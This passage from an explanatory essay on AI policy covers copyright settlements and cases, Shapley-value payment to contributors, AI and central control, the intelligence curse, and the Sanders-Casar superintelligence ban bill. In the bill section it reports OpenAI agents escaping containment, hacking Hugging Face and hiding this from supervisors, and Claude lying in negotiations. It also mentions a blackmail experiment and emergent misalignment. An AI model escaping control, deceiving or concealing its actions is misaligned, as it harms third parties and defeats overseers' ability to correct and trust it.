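Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that conversations with a private model belong to the company that owns it, which can use them to improve the model while competitors have less and less public text to learn from. What an AI agent finds out for itself can stay private in the same way. Stack Overflow has begun to test a site where agents share solutions with one another. Pang and colleagues' interviewees suggested that people could get help from AI privately and then post the checked result. Without such sharing, thousands of agents may solve the same problem separately, and knowledge will keep growing mainly in records that only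 their owners can read.

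## The authors' settlement and who gains from AI

AI companies built their private stores of text partly from other people's books. In August 2024, the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction writers, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic, accusing it of copying their work without permission to train Claude. Anthropic settled the case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion, though mostly because of how it had obtained the books.

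### What Anthropic paid for

Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate collections. It could have bought them, but Dario Amodei wanted to avoid what he called the "legal/practice/business slog". From 2024, the company also bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It put all these files in a central library that it meant to keep forever, and its engineers picked books from it to train models.

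American law permits some copying without the owner's consent as "fair use". Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Alsup applied this test to each use separately. He called training "exceedingly transformative" and found it fair, comparing Claude to a reader who hopes to become a writer. Readers may have to pay for a book once, but nobody charges them again each time they remember it or draw on it in their own writing. Alsup assumed that the models had memorised the authors' books almost word for word, but he still found training fair because Anthropic's filters kept copies from reaching users, and the authors didn't claim otherwise.

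He also allowed the scanning of purchased books, since each file replaced one paper copy. He did not excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books, which the company had kept even after deciding never to train on some of them.

The comparison with a reader ignores scale. Two days later Vince Chhabria, a judge in the same district, objected in a similar case against Meta that teaching people to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person produce countless competing works. Alsup's reasoning also leaves authors with very little, because a company may buy a novel second-hand, which earns the author nothing, and train on it without paying any more. Yet Alsup accepted that the books were valuable to Anthropic. He wrote that it could have trained without them, but would have had to spend more on, for example, staff writers to produce examples of good prose.

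The parties settled before a trial over the pirated copies. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). The $1.5 billion settlement covers 482,460 works, or about $3,100 per work. That is about four times the legal minimum of $750 for infringement, but 2 percent of the $150,000 maximum. At the maximum, Anthropic would have owed about $72 billion, though the judge noted that a verdict of many billions might not have survived a constitutional challenge.

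Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports claims for 440,490 of the works, or 91.3 percent. By some estimates, fewer than 10 percent of eligible people take part in an average class action. The judge cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.6 million, which leaves roughly $3,170 per claimed work before other costs, and authors often have to share this with their publishers. According to Silicon Canals, Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in September 2027. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website gave the week of November 23, 2026 as the expected date for first payments of about 70 percent of each award. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that two law firms are appealing their exclusion from the fees.

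The settlement doesn't give authors a right to payment for training, though Fortune's (2026) report that Anthropic would pay them after using pirated books to train Claude can give that impression. Alsup had already found training lawful, and Anthropic says it never sold a model trained on the two largest pirate collections. The company must destroy its original files from both. Authors gave up only claims over past copying, so they can still sue over Claude's outputs or anything the company did after August 25, 2025.

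Alsup's order put Anthropic's annual revenue at over $1 billion, so the $1.5 billion settlement looked enormous in 2025. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $100 billion a year, by Benjamin Todd's count in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). At that rate, they take in $1.5 billion every five and a half days. *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026) reports that some authors consider the payment small beside the continuing threat from generative AI.

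### Does a model contain the works it trained on?

Alsup only assumed that the models held copies. Two European courts had to decide the point in November 2025, and they reached opposite conclusions.

The Munich case was about nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had typed simple requests into ChatGPT, asking, for example, for the chorus of "Atemlos", and received lyrics that were either exact or slightly altered. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that this was enough to persuade the judges that the model itself contained copies. OpenAI objected that ChatGPT only strings likely words together. According to Hogan Lovells, the judges considered it irrelevant that the model stores lyrics as probability values.

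The judges held that German law's exception for text and data mining covers only assembling training data, not training that leaves songs inside a model. They ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, disclose its revenue from them and pay damages. OpenAI appealed in December (MME, 2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court. The Munich court also largely sided with GEMA in a case against the music generator Suno (laut.de, *KI-Urteil*, 2026), but that judgment isn't final either.

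The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by Stability AI. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty Images, a picture agency, dropped a key part of its case because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Getty still argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy", which would make importing it unlawful. The judge called this "entirely misconceived" because the model's weights had never contained or stored a copy of a photograph and were purely the product of learned patterns (quoted in Sookman, 2025). Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the case is about to reach the Court of Appeal.

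| Case | Did the judges treat the model as containing copies? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Assumed so for the sake of argument | Training lawful, pirated library not |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | Yes, for nine song lyrics | OpenAI must stop, disclose revenue and pay damages; under appeal |
| *Getty v. Stability AI* | No | Copyright claim dismissed; under appeal |

Both European findings could be right about the facts, because a model may memorise one work and not another. When a model recited famous passages, the tracing studies found near-copies of them in its training text, but they found no clear copying in its ordinary answers. A hit song probably appears in the training text many times, while a single photograph may leave nothing recoverable in the model.

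A rule based on memorisation therefore helps the owners of famous works most and does little for people whose writing improved a model without leaving a copy in it. Copyright doesn't protect methods or ideas, as Alsup pointed out, and methods seem to be much of what models learn from their sources. A programmer whose code helped a model learn to calculate slopes would have no claim in any of these cases.

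### What would a fair share be?

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, and Glen Weyl think such people should be paid. In *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society* (2018), they argue for treating data as labour, whereas companies usually treat it as a by-product that belongs to whoever collects it. They want organisations like unions to bargain over the price of data.

One argument for paying contributors is that AI companies sell something they couldn't have made without them. Another is that people are contributing less to public forums now that chatbots answer their questions, and payment could give them a reason to continue. An argument against payment is that writers have always learned from earlier writers for free, and contributors get useful tools in return. But that exchange is less mutual than it used to be. Someone who learned from a public forum could answer the next person's question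 there, but a company that trains on the forum may charge the forum's members for answers.

If contributors deserve a share, we need a way to divide the money. A common proposal is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Each contributor receives the amount they add to the total value when they join those who came before them, averaged over every possible order of joining.

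For example, Ana and Ben have each written a guide to the same repair, and Carla has kept records of a hundred repairs. A model is worth $60 if it has Carla's records and at least one of the guides, and nothing otherwise.

| Order of arrival | Ana adds | Ben adds | Carla adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Carla | $0 | $0 | $60 |
| Ana, Carla, Ben | $0 | $0 | $60 |
| Ben, Ana, Carla | $0 | $0 | $60 |
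| Ben, Carla, Ana | $0 | $0 | $60 |
| Carla, Ana, Ben | $60 | $0 | $0 |
| Carla, Ben, Ana | $0 | $60 | $0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **$10** | **$10** | **$40** |

If only Ana or only Ben withdrew their guide, the model would still be worth $60. Paying each person only the value the model would lose without their guide would therefore give them both nothing, even though the model would be worthless if both withdrew.

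On a larger scale, the company that trains the model has to count as a contributor too. Suppose a model trained on n similar books is worth

$100 billion × n / (n + 1,000)

and nothing without the company. With a million books, it is worth $99.9 billion. Removing one book lowers the value by about $100, while removing all of them lowers it to zero. Each author's payment then depends heavily on the rule:

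| Rule | Payment per author |
|---|---|
| What the model would lose without that one book | about $100 |
| Shapley value, with every author separate | about $590 |
| Shapley value, with all authors acting as one group | about $50,000 |

When the authors are separate, the company gets more than 99 percent of the value, because in nearly every order in which the parties could join, it joins after plenty of books have been added. When the authors offer all their books or none, there are only two parties and neither can create anything without the other, so they split the value equally.

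The figures are invented and leave out the company's costs, but they are a good argument for Lanier and Weyl's unions, since organising the authors raises their payment far more than measuring each contribution precisely. Such a union would have to include almost every author, because if half of them withheld their books, the model would lose only about $100 million of its $99.9 billion. Authors would also find it hard to withhold books that companies have already bought and scanned.

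Nobody can calculate exact Shapley values for a large model, because that would require training a separate model for every possible group of contributors. Three contributors form eight groups, counting the empty one, and twenty form more than a million. Methods for tracing an answer to its sources could provide estimates, but different methods often give different results.

### When local knowledge moves to the centre

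Books record some knowledge, but much valuable knowledge exists only in people's heads. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because planners can't know everything that people on the spot know. He concluded that those people have to make many of the decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens if AI can record and process this knowledge.

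In their main example, a manager runs a café for a franchise. She can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes, but no contract can specify that effort in advance. How much she gains from this effort depends partly on what she could earn if talks with headquarters broke down. If she owns the store and the ovens, she can carry on alone, which she can't do if headquarters owns them.

While the knowledge stays in her head, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show, it is better for her to own the café. Headquarters can't use the ovens productively without her knowledge, so owning them doesn't improve its incentives, but it does improve hers. Once software can extract the knowledge, for instance from sales data, headquarters can own the knowledge and the ovens together and coordinate all its cafés. In a franchise with two managers, central ownership is sure to produce more if

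λ > 1 + 3α

λ is the number of times more that a manager's extra effort yields when headquarters runs both cafés together. α is the fraction of its usual yield that she could get without headquarters.

The condition comes from dividing the proceeds by Shapley value. Suppose her extra effort is worth 1 when she and headquarters work with only her café. In one of the six orders of arrival, she joins just after headquarters. In three, she arrives before headquarters and works alone, because managers can't team up without headquarters in the model. In the other two she arrives last, and ownership makes no difference. Leaving those two aside, her effort earns her a return of 1/6 + α/2 if she owns the café and λ/6 if headquarters owns everything. Headquarters ownership gives her the larger return when λ exceeds 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, this requires coordination to raise the yield of her effort by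 more than 60 percent.

Headquarters must also be able to process all this information. With ten cafés and the same α, λ must exceed about 2.5 if headquarters can process information from only five of them, but only about 1.24 if it can process information from all ten. AI thus favours central control in two ways, by making knowledge easier to transfer and by letting one decision-maker use more of it.

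The condition is about total output, which can rise while the manager's position gets worse. Under central ownership she has no fallback, so she has less to bargain with. In the 1980s, the chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to decide when its stores should bake and when they should hand out free samples. Its co-founder said that a manager's responsibility was to carry out the plan, "not to plan". Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also note that single-store businesses' share of American retail sales and jobs fell from about half to a third between 1977 and 2007. These trends fit the model, but they predate LLMs and could have other causes.

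AI can also move knowledge away from the centre. The owner of an independent café can now ask a chatbot for advice on pricing or suppliers that once required a head office. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this could favour small businesses in some cases, and that people may still have an advantage in rare situations or be required by law to make certain decisions. They still expect the centre to gain wherever coordination is very important. Their argument is most convincing for chains of similar outlets, where one plan can serve them all, and less convincing for a business whose customers value its differences.

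### The intelligence curse

In the café model, headquarters still needs a manager, but under the Agent framing it might eventually need nobody. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI to replace office workers from the bottom of a company upwards, with firms first hiring fewer juniors, then laying off those they have, and finally replacing managers and perhaps executives. A firm that would rather keep its staff may have to follow its competitors. Income would then go to the owners of capital, natural resources and AI systems.

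Drago and Laine's main concern is what this does to politics. They compare it to the "resource curse", the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their citizens because their revenue comes from oil rather than taxes on people's work. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 is wages, and the government taxes all income at 30 percent. It collects 30, including 18 from wages. If AI doubles output to 200 but cuts wages to 20, the government collects 60, including only 6 from wages. Its revenue doubles, but the share from wages falls from 60 to 10 percent. A ruler could then let schools decline without losing much revenue.

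The resource curse is disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and it saves much of its oil income in a public fund. A government that has to win elections needs its citizens' votes even if it doesn't need their taxes. Drago and Laine think the curse can be avoided. They want to strengthen democratic institutions, put AI in the hands of ordinary people, and defend against AI catastrophes without concentrating power.

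The economic part of the argument is also uncertain. Drago and Laine cite a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse as machines take over every task. In another version, machines can never do some tasks, and wages fall sharply and then recover. The evidence from 2026 doesn't show which version is closer to the truth, since AI agents now finish many freelance projects well but still fall short in ordinary research.

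Economic importance still gives people political power, since workers who can strike have a way to resist a government that ignores elections. The curse is therefore more dangerous in countries where people have few other ways to hold their rulers to account.

### DeLong's forecast a year later

Brad DeLong doubts that AI companies will make large profits. In *The AI-Bubble's Most Likely Endgame Looks to Be Not Apocalypse* (2025), he predicted that selling access to private models would be a "lousy" business because running costs are high, rivals soon catch up, and Google, Facebook and Amazon will give away similar services to protect their existing monopolies. He expected investors to panic eventually, but data centres, better power grids and open software would remain, and their value would spread "broadly and equitably".

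Rivals have stayed close. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model anyone can download, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3. A company with a three-month lead can't charge as much as a secure monopoly could.

Customers have nevertheless paid far more than DeLong's account suggests they would. According to Todd, superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. Some buyers evidently value a three-month lead highly. But DeLong's forecast was about profit, and a company can have huge revenue while spending even more on computing power. The chipmaker Nvidia, which DeLong had named among the companies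 making money from the boom, is much more clearly profitable. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports net income of $65.3 billion on quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion.

Investors also became nervous in the autumn, as DeLong expected. On November 5, the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters reported worries about financing and the return on AI spending, which fit DeLong's argument, but also about whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the construction of data centres. The fall is much smaller than the crash he predicted, and it is weak evidence of whether the companies will eventually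 make money.

DeLong's claim that the benefits will be spread equitably is the hardest to test, because much of the benefit of a free or cheap model never appears in anyone's accounts. A student who gets good explanations for free gains even if no company does. But cheap access doesn't compensate the people whose writing trained the model or replace the wages of those who lose their jobs to it. Both groups could be worse off even if DeLong is right about thin profits.

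### Ways to share the gains

Licensing is the remedy closest to existing law. Meese reports that GEMA wants fees for training, for outputs and for what users later do with those outputs. Licensing is clearly workable in some cases, since Alsup noted that one large technology company made a deal with a major publisher, while Anthropic let its own talks with publishers lapse. Licences suit rights holders who are already organised, such as members of a collecting society, which can bargain for them as a group. However, fees that are trivial for a company with tens of billions in revenue could stop a university or a small firm from training a model at all. Licensing could therefore pay authors while also strengthening the largest AI companies.

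A levy would charge AI companies in proportion to their revenue. Germany has long charged makers of copying equipment a fee, which collecting societies distribute to rights holders. A levy of 1 percent on $100 billion of AI revenue would raise $1 billion a year. Dividing that equally among the 482,460 works in the Anthropic settlement would yield about $2,070 per work. But if the money were divided by length across ten trillion tokens of training text, a novel of 130,000 tokens would earn $13. Paying everyone would mean mostly tiny payments, so the levy would probably do more good by funding new contributions, such as public forums, reference works and local reporting.

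Public models would give people access to AI instead of money. A government could pay for a model and let anyone run it, as Swiss universities did on a modest scale with Apertus in 2025. This would help the independent café owner more than any licence fee, and would limit what private companies can charge. But keeping such a model close to the best ones would be expensive, and contributors would receive only the use of it.

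With shared ownership, a public fund would hold shares in AI companies and pay everyone a dividend, much as Alaska does with income from its oil fund. Nobody would have to measure each person's contribution. If future systems learned mainly by trial and error, they would depend less on authors' work and the case for licence fees would weaken, but the dividends would continue. Dividends alone wouldn't give citizens control over the companies, though, and the fund would lose value whenever AI shares fell.

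The remedies also depend on different forecasts about profit. Shared ownership pays well only if AI companies become very profitable, which is when the intelligence curse is most worrying. If DeLong is right, the fund will hold shares in companies that make little profit, but a levy on revenue will still bring in money. A government that can't tell which forecast is right could adopt both remedies.

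## The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders has used both framings to argue for AI legislation. In June 2026 he introduced a bill for a public fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. In a *New York Times* op-ed quoted by Townhall, he justified a public stake by saying that AI is "built on the collective knowledge of humanity". In September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that Sanders asked whether people really want a machine that "could act independently of human control".

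The two views are compatible, but they lead to different laws. Legislators will want to redistribute money if they worry about who owns the product of shared knowledge, and to restrict that product if they worry about what it might do.

### What the bill would do

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban systems that outperform humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, and systems that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks and those that could easily be modified to do so.

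The bill would also ban AI systems that have a "precursor" to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits, even for a company's internal use.

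The bill would immediately stop work on other advanced AI, defined as AI whose training took 10²⁵ or more operations. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the model's parameters times its training tokens. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so the limit is roughly 32 times higher. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach it after about 17 trillion tokens.

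The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

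Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. In an early summary, the sponsors also proposed a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as the forced dissolution of a company.

### The case for it and the case against

Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let AI companies make their products more advanced if their leaders admit they are losing control. He compares the possible harm to the Chernobyl disaster or a pandemic. Casar says no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Several employees of AI companies support the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group.

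Sanders also pointed to a real incident. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face, looking for answers to their assignment. They tried to hide this and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. This is much better evidence for the Agent framing than the blackmail experiment, because the company they attacked was real. But the agents' goal still came from people, and one incident is little evidence of how often such things happen.

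Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. The sponsors' press release stated that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and the bill lists both abilities as precursors. Claude Opus 4.6 showed a third listed trait when it lied in negotiations while running a simulated business. The sponsors could reply that systems with these traits are the ones to stop. But then the ban on precursors would do far more than the temporary pause and would be hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI.

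Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. This part of the bill is easier to defend, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. A law that punished only intentional violations would miss most of the cases that worry the sponsors. The penalties would be fairer, though, if developers could tell in advance what counts as "greatly" accelerating research. The nonprofit evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. Lawyers could dispute whether that speedup qualifies.

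The AI researcher Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI companies, also opposes the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), written before the bill's full text came out, he supports an AI agency and perhaps a pause of several years. He rejects a permanent ban by one country because he thinks it would leave the United States behind. He also calls the proposal naive about how hard it is to measure AI against people.

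The word "superintelligence" has also become harder to use in law. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an executive order of September 29 that replaces the term "artificial intelligence". President Trump had said he would call it "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. The administration's name for all AI is now nearly the same as the bill's name for what it would criminalize. *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* (Hammond, 2026) uses the new term more narrowly, for "highly persistent, goal-directed agents" that exceed human experts in several ways, which is close to the Agent framing.

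The bill was unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" in the next Congress, limited to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. He thinks it might attract some Republicans.

### How the bill looks under the Anthology framing

A legislator who regarded AI as access to shared knowledge would reject much of the bill but not all of it.

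| Provision | Likely verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on outperforming humans | Oppose | A store of everyone's knowledge should know more than any one person |
| Ban on help with weapons and hacking | Support | Some knowledge is dangerous in the wrong hands, even if the system has no goals |
| Ban on deceiving humans | Rewrite | Fraud and accuracy rules could deal with false output without asking what a model intends |
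| Ban on self-modification and automated AI research | Oppose | Without goals of its own, a better system is only a better tool |
| Pause | Mostly oppose | It delays access, though it could give authors time to bargain |
| New department | Support, with other duties | Payment, accuracy and competition also need a regulator |
| Prison for possession | Oppose | It could reach someone who merely downloaded an open-weight model |

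The scope of the ban on outperforming humans also depends on which humans a system is compared with. Current models can already answer questions on more subjects than any individual can. But no system meets the standard of Genewein and colleagues, who compare a superintelligence with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts. Depending on the comparison it used, a court could find that current models are already superintelligent or might never find that any system is.

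The limit of 10²⁵ operations should satisfy neither side, because it measures the computing used in training, which is at best a rough guide to a model's ability and no guide to its goals. A smaller model trained below the limit could work as an agent for days in a good harness, while a larger one that only answered questions would exceed it.

Charters pose a different problem for the Anthology legislator, because the largest companies can most easily afford the lawyers and tests needed to get one. A system meant to restrain these companies could therefore also protect them from competitors.

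### The European rule on training content

A rule in the European Union's AI Act fits the Anthology framing much better. Since August 2, 2025, it has required providers of general-purpose models, including open-weight models, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

In the European Commission's template, providers state the types of data they used and their approximate size. For text, the options are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Providers must name large public datasets, describe other sources such as user data and AI-generated text, and list the top 10 percent of the websites they scraped, ranked by how much they took from each. Small companies can list fewer websites. The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning.

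The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since August 2, 2026. It can demand information and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, as much as the Anthropic settlement. The office checks whether the summary is complete, but does not check each work for copyright infringement.

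The summary helps a newspaper that wants to know whether a company scraped its site, but it helps individual writers much less. A company that scraped a million websites could leave 900,000 of them off the list, and the list doesn't show which pages of a named site went into training. The TRAIN Act, a US bill listed in the law firm Steptoe's legislative tracker (2026), would let copyright owners find out more directly, by subpoena, which of their works a developer used. The subpoena would help people with a particular work in mind, while anyone can read the European summary.

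An employer could not learn how a model behaves from either one. The 6,000 examples of flawed code that caused emergent misalignment, at 300 tokens each, would make up less than one five-millionth of a 10-trillion-token training set. A truthful summary of the training data could cover them in a line about programming data.

Besides requiring the summary, the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and requires its provider to test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The same threshold would trigger a pause under Sanders and Casar's bill. The AI Act therefore treats models both as products of human material and as possible sources of danger.

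### Who should decide?

On November 30, 2026, the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office said Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

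Most governments could sign a principle of human control without changing much. A researcher with ten minutes to check each hour of agents' work would still formally be in control. The principle also doesn't specify which humans should have control. A company that directs its AI perfectly would satisfy it, even if everyone else lost influence.

AI company leaders were already arguing about whether people should keep this power. Axios reported on November 25, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand decisions to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human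 control over to AI* (2026), Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering free will. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction works for a car with a chosen destination, but less well in a benefits office. Farrell and Shalizi's account of bureaucracy suggests that deciding thousands of unclear cases there amounts to making policy. On the Anthology framing, handing such decisions to an AI means handing them to the people who train and instruct it, while on the Agent framing those people may lose control too. A legislator with either view therefore has reason to ask who can overrule the system and whether they have time to do so.

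### Two ways to be wrong

A government could restrict AI to prevent a dangerous agent that would never have emerged anyway. Sick people would then wait longer for treatments that AI might have helped find, and students and small firms would lose cheap access to knowledge. The bill's pause could also last much longer than its sponsors intend, because a president or Congress could prolong it by not staffing the department.

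Alternatively, a dangerous agent could arrive in a country whose laws cover only training data and royalties. Regulators would know which websites the system had learned from, but might have no power to inspect it, limit its access to other computers or shut it down.

A simple calculation helps to compare these mistakes. Suppose a rule costs C in lost benefits whether or not a dangerous agent arrives. Let p be the probability that one arrives, D the damage it would do without the rule, and e the fraction of that damage the rule would prevent. The rule is worth having if

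p × e × D > C

If the damage is 100 times the cost of the rule and the rule prevents half of it, the rule is worth adopting when p is above 2 percent. If companies abroad would build the same agent anyway and the rule prevents only 2 percent of the damage, p has to be above 50 percent. Marcus's objection to a ban by one country is about e, the share of the damage the rule prevents, so a supporter can't answer it just by arguing that the danger is likely. The bill's provisions on international agreements matter because they could increase that share.

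The calculation is less useful if D is human extinction. D is then so large that almost any rule passes the test, even a bad one, and small guesses about p and e determine the result. The calculation also ignores how easily people can correct a mistake. Congress can repeal an unnecessary pause, although research that has moved abroad may not return. The harm from an agent that has escaped control may be irreversible. This difference is a good reason to accept some unnecessary caution, but it supports a temporary pause better than a permanent ban.

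### Rules that suit both framings

Some measures are worth having whether advanced AI is a store of knowledge or an autonomous agent. The clearest case is testing whether models can help with weapons and hacking, because even a store of knowledge is dangerous if it explains how to make a pathogen. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would set up a federal testing programme in the Department of Energy. Its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times that of the Sanders and Casar bill. According to CongressDocket, the Hawley bill's definition of superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation.

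Incident reports and independent checks are also useful either way, since they can reveal an agent that broke into a server or a chatbot that gave thousands of people the same false medical advice. A draft bill from the Office of Rep. Obernolte defines "critical safety incident" and provides for independent verification organisations. Limits on what an AI system can do with a company's accounts protect against both a goal-directed agent and an error-prone tool. According to Common Dreams, the Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidelines for deploying agents safely.

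Better records of training data, with detail on the small, late stages of training, would let authors look for their work and investigators look for the cause of bad behaviour. Companies could give sensitive details to a regulator without publishing them.

Marcus recommends a standard from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. Developers could continue to build narrow tools and systems well below the frontier, but could build more intelligent, general and autonomous systems only after showing an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they can align, control and oversee them. The rule is attractive because the burden it puts on developers depends partly on which framing is right. A developer should find it easier to show that people can control a new model if the model is only a better way to consult human knowledge, and should fail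 to show this if the model pursues goals against instructions.

Nobody yet knows how to provide such assurance for the most capable models, and the UK AI Security Institute finds that they are becoming harder to monitor. Until that changes, a strict authority would have to refuse nearly every application, and the standard would work much like the ban that Marcus opposes. A lenient authority could start by requiring evidence that developers can already produce, such as tests of whether agents stay inside their permitted systems and stop when told to. It could then require more as the methods improve.
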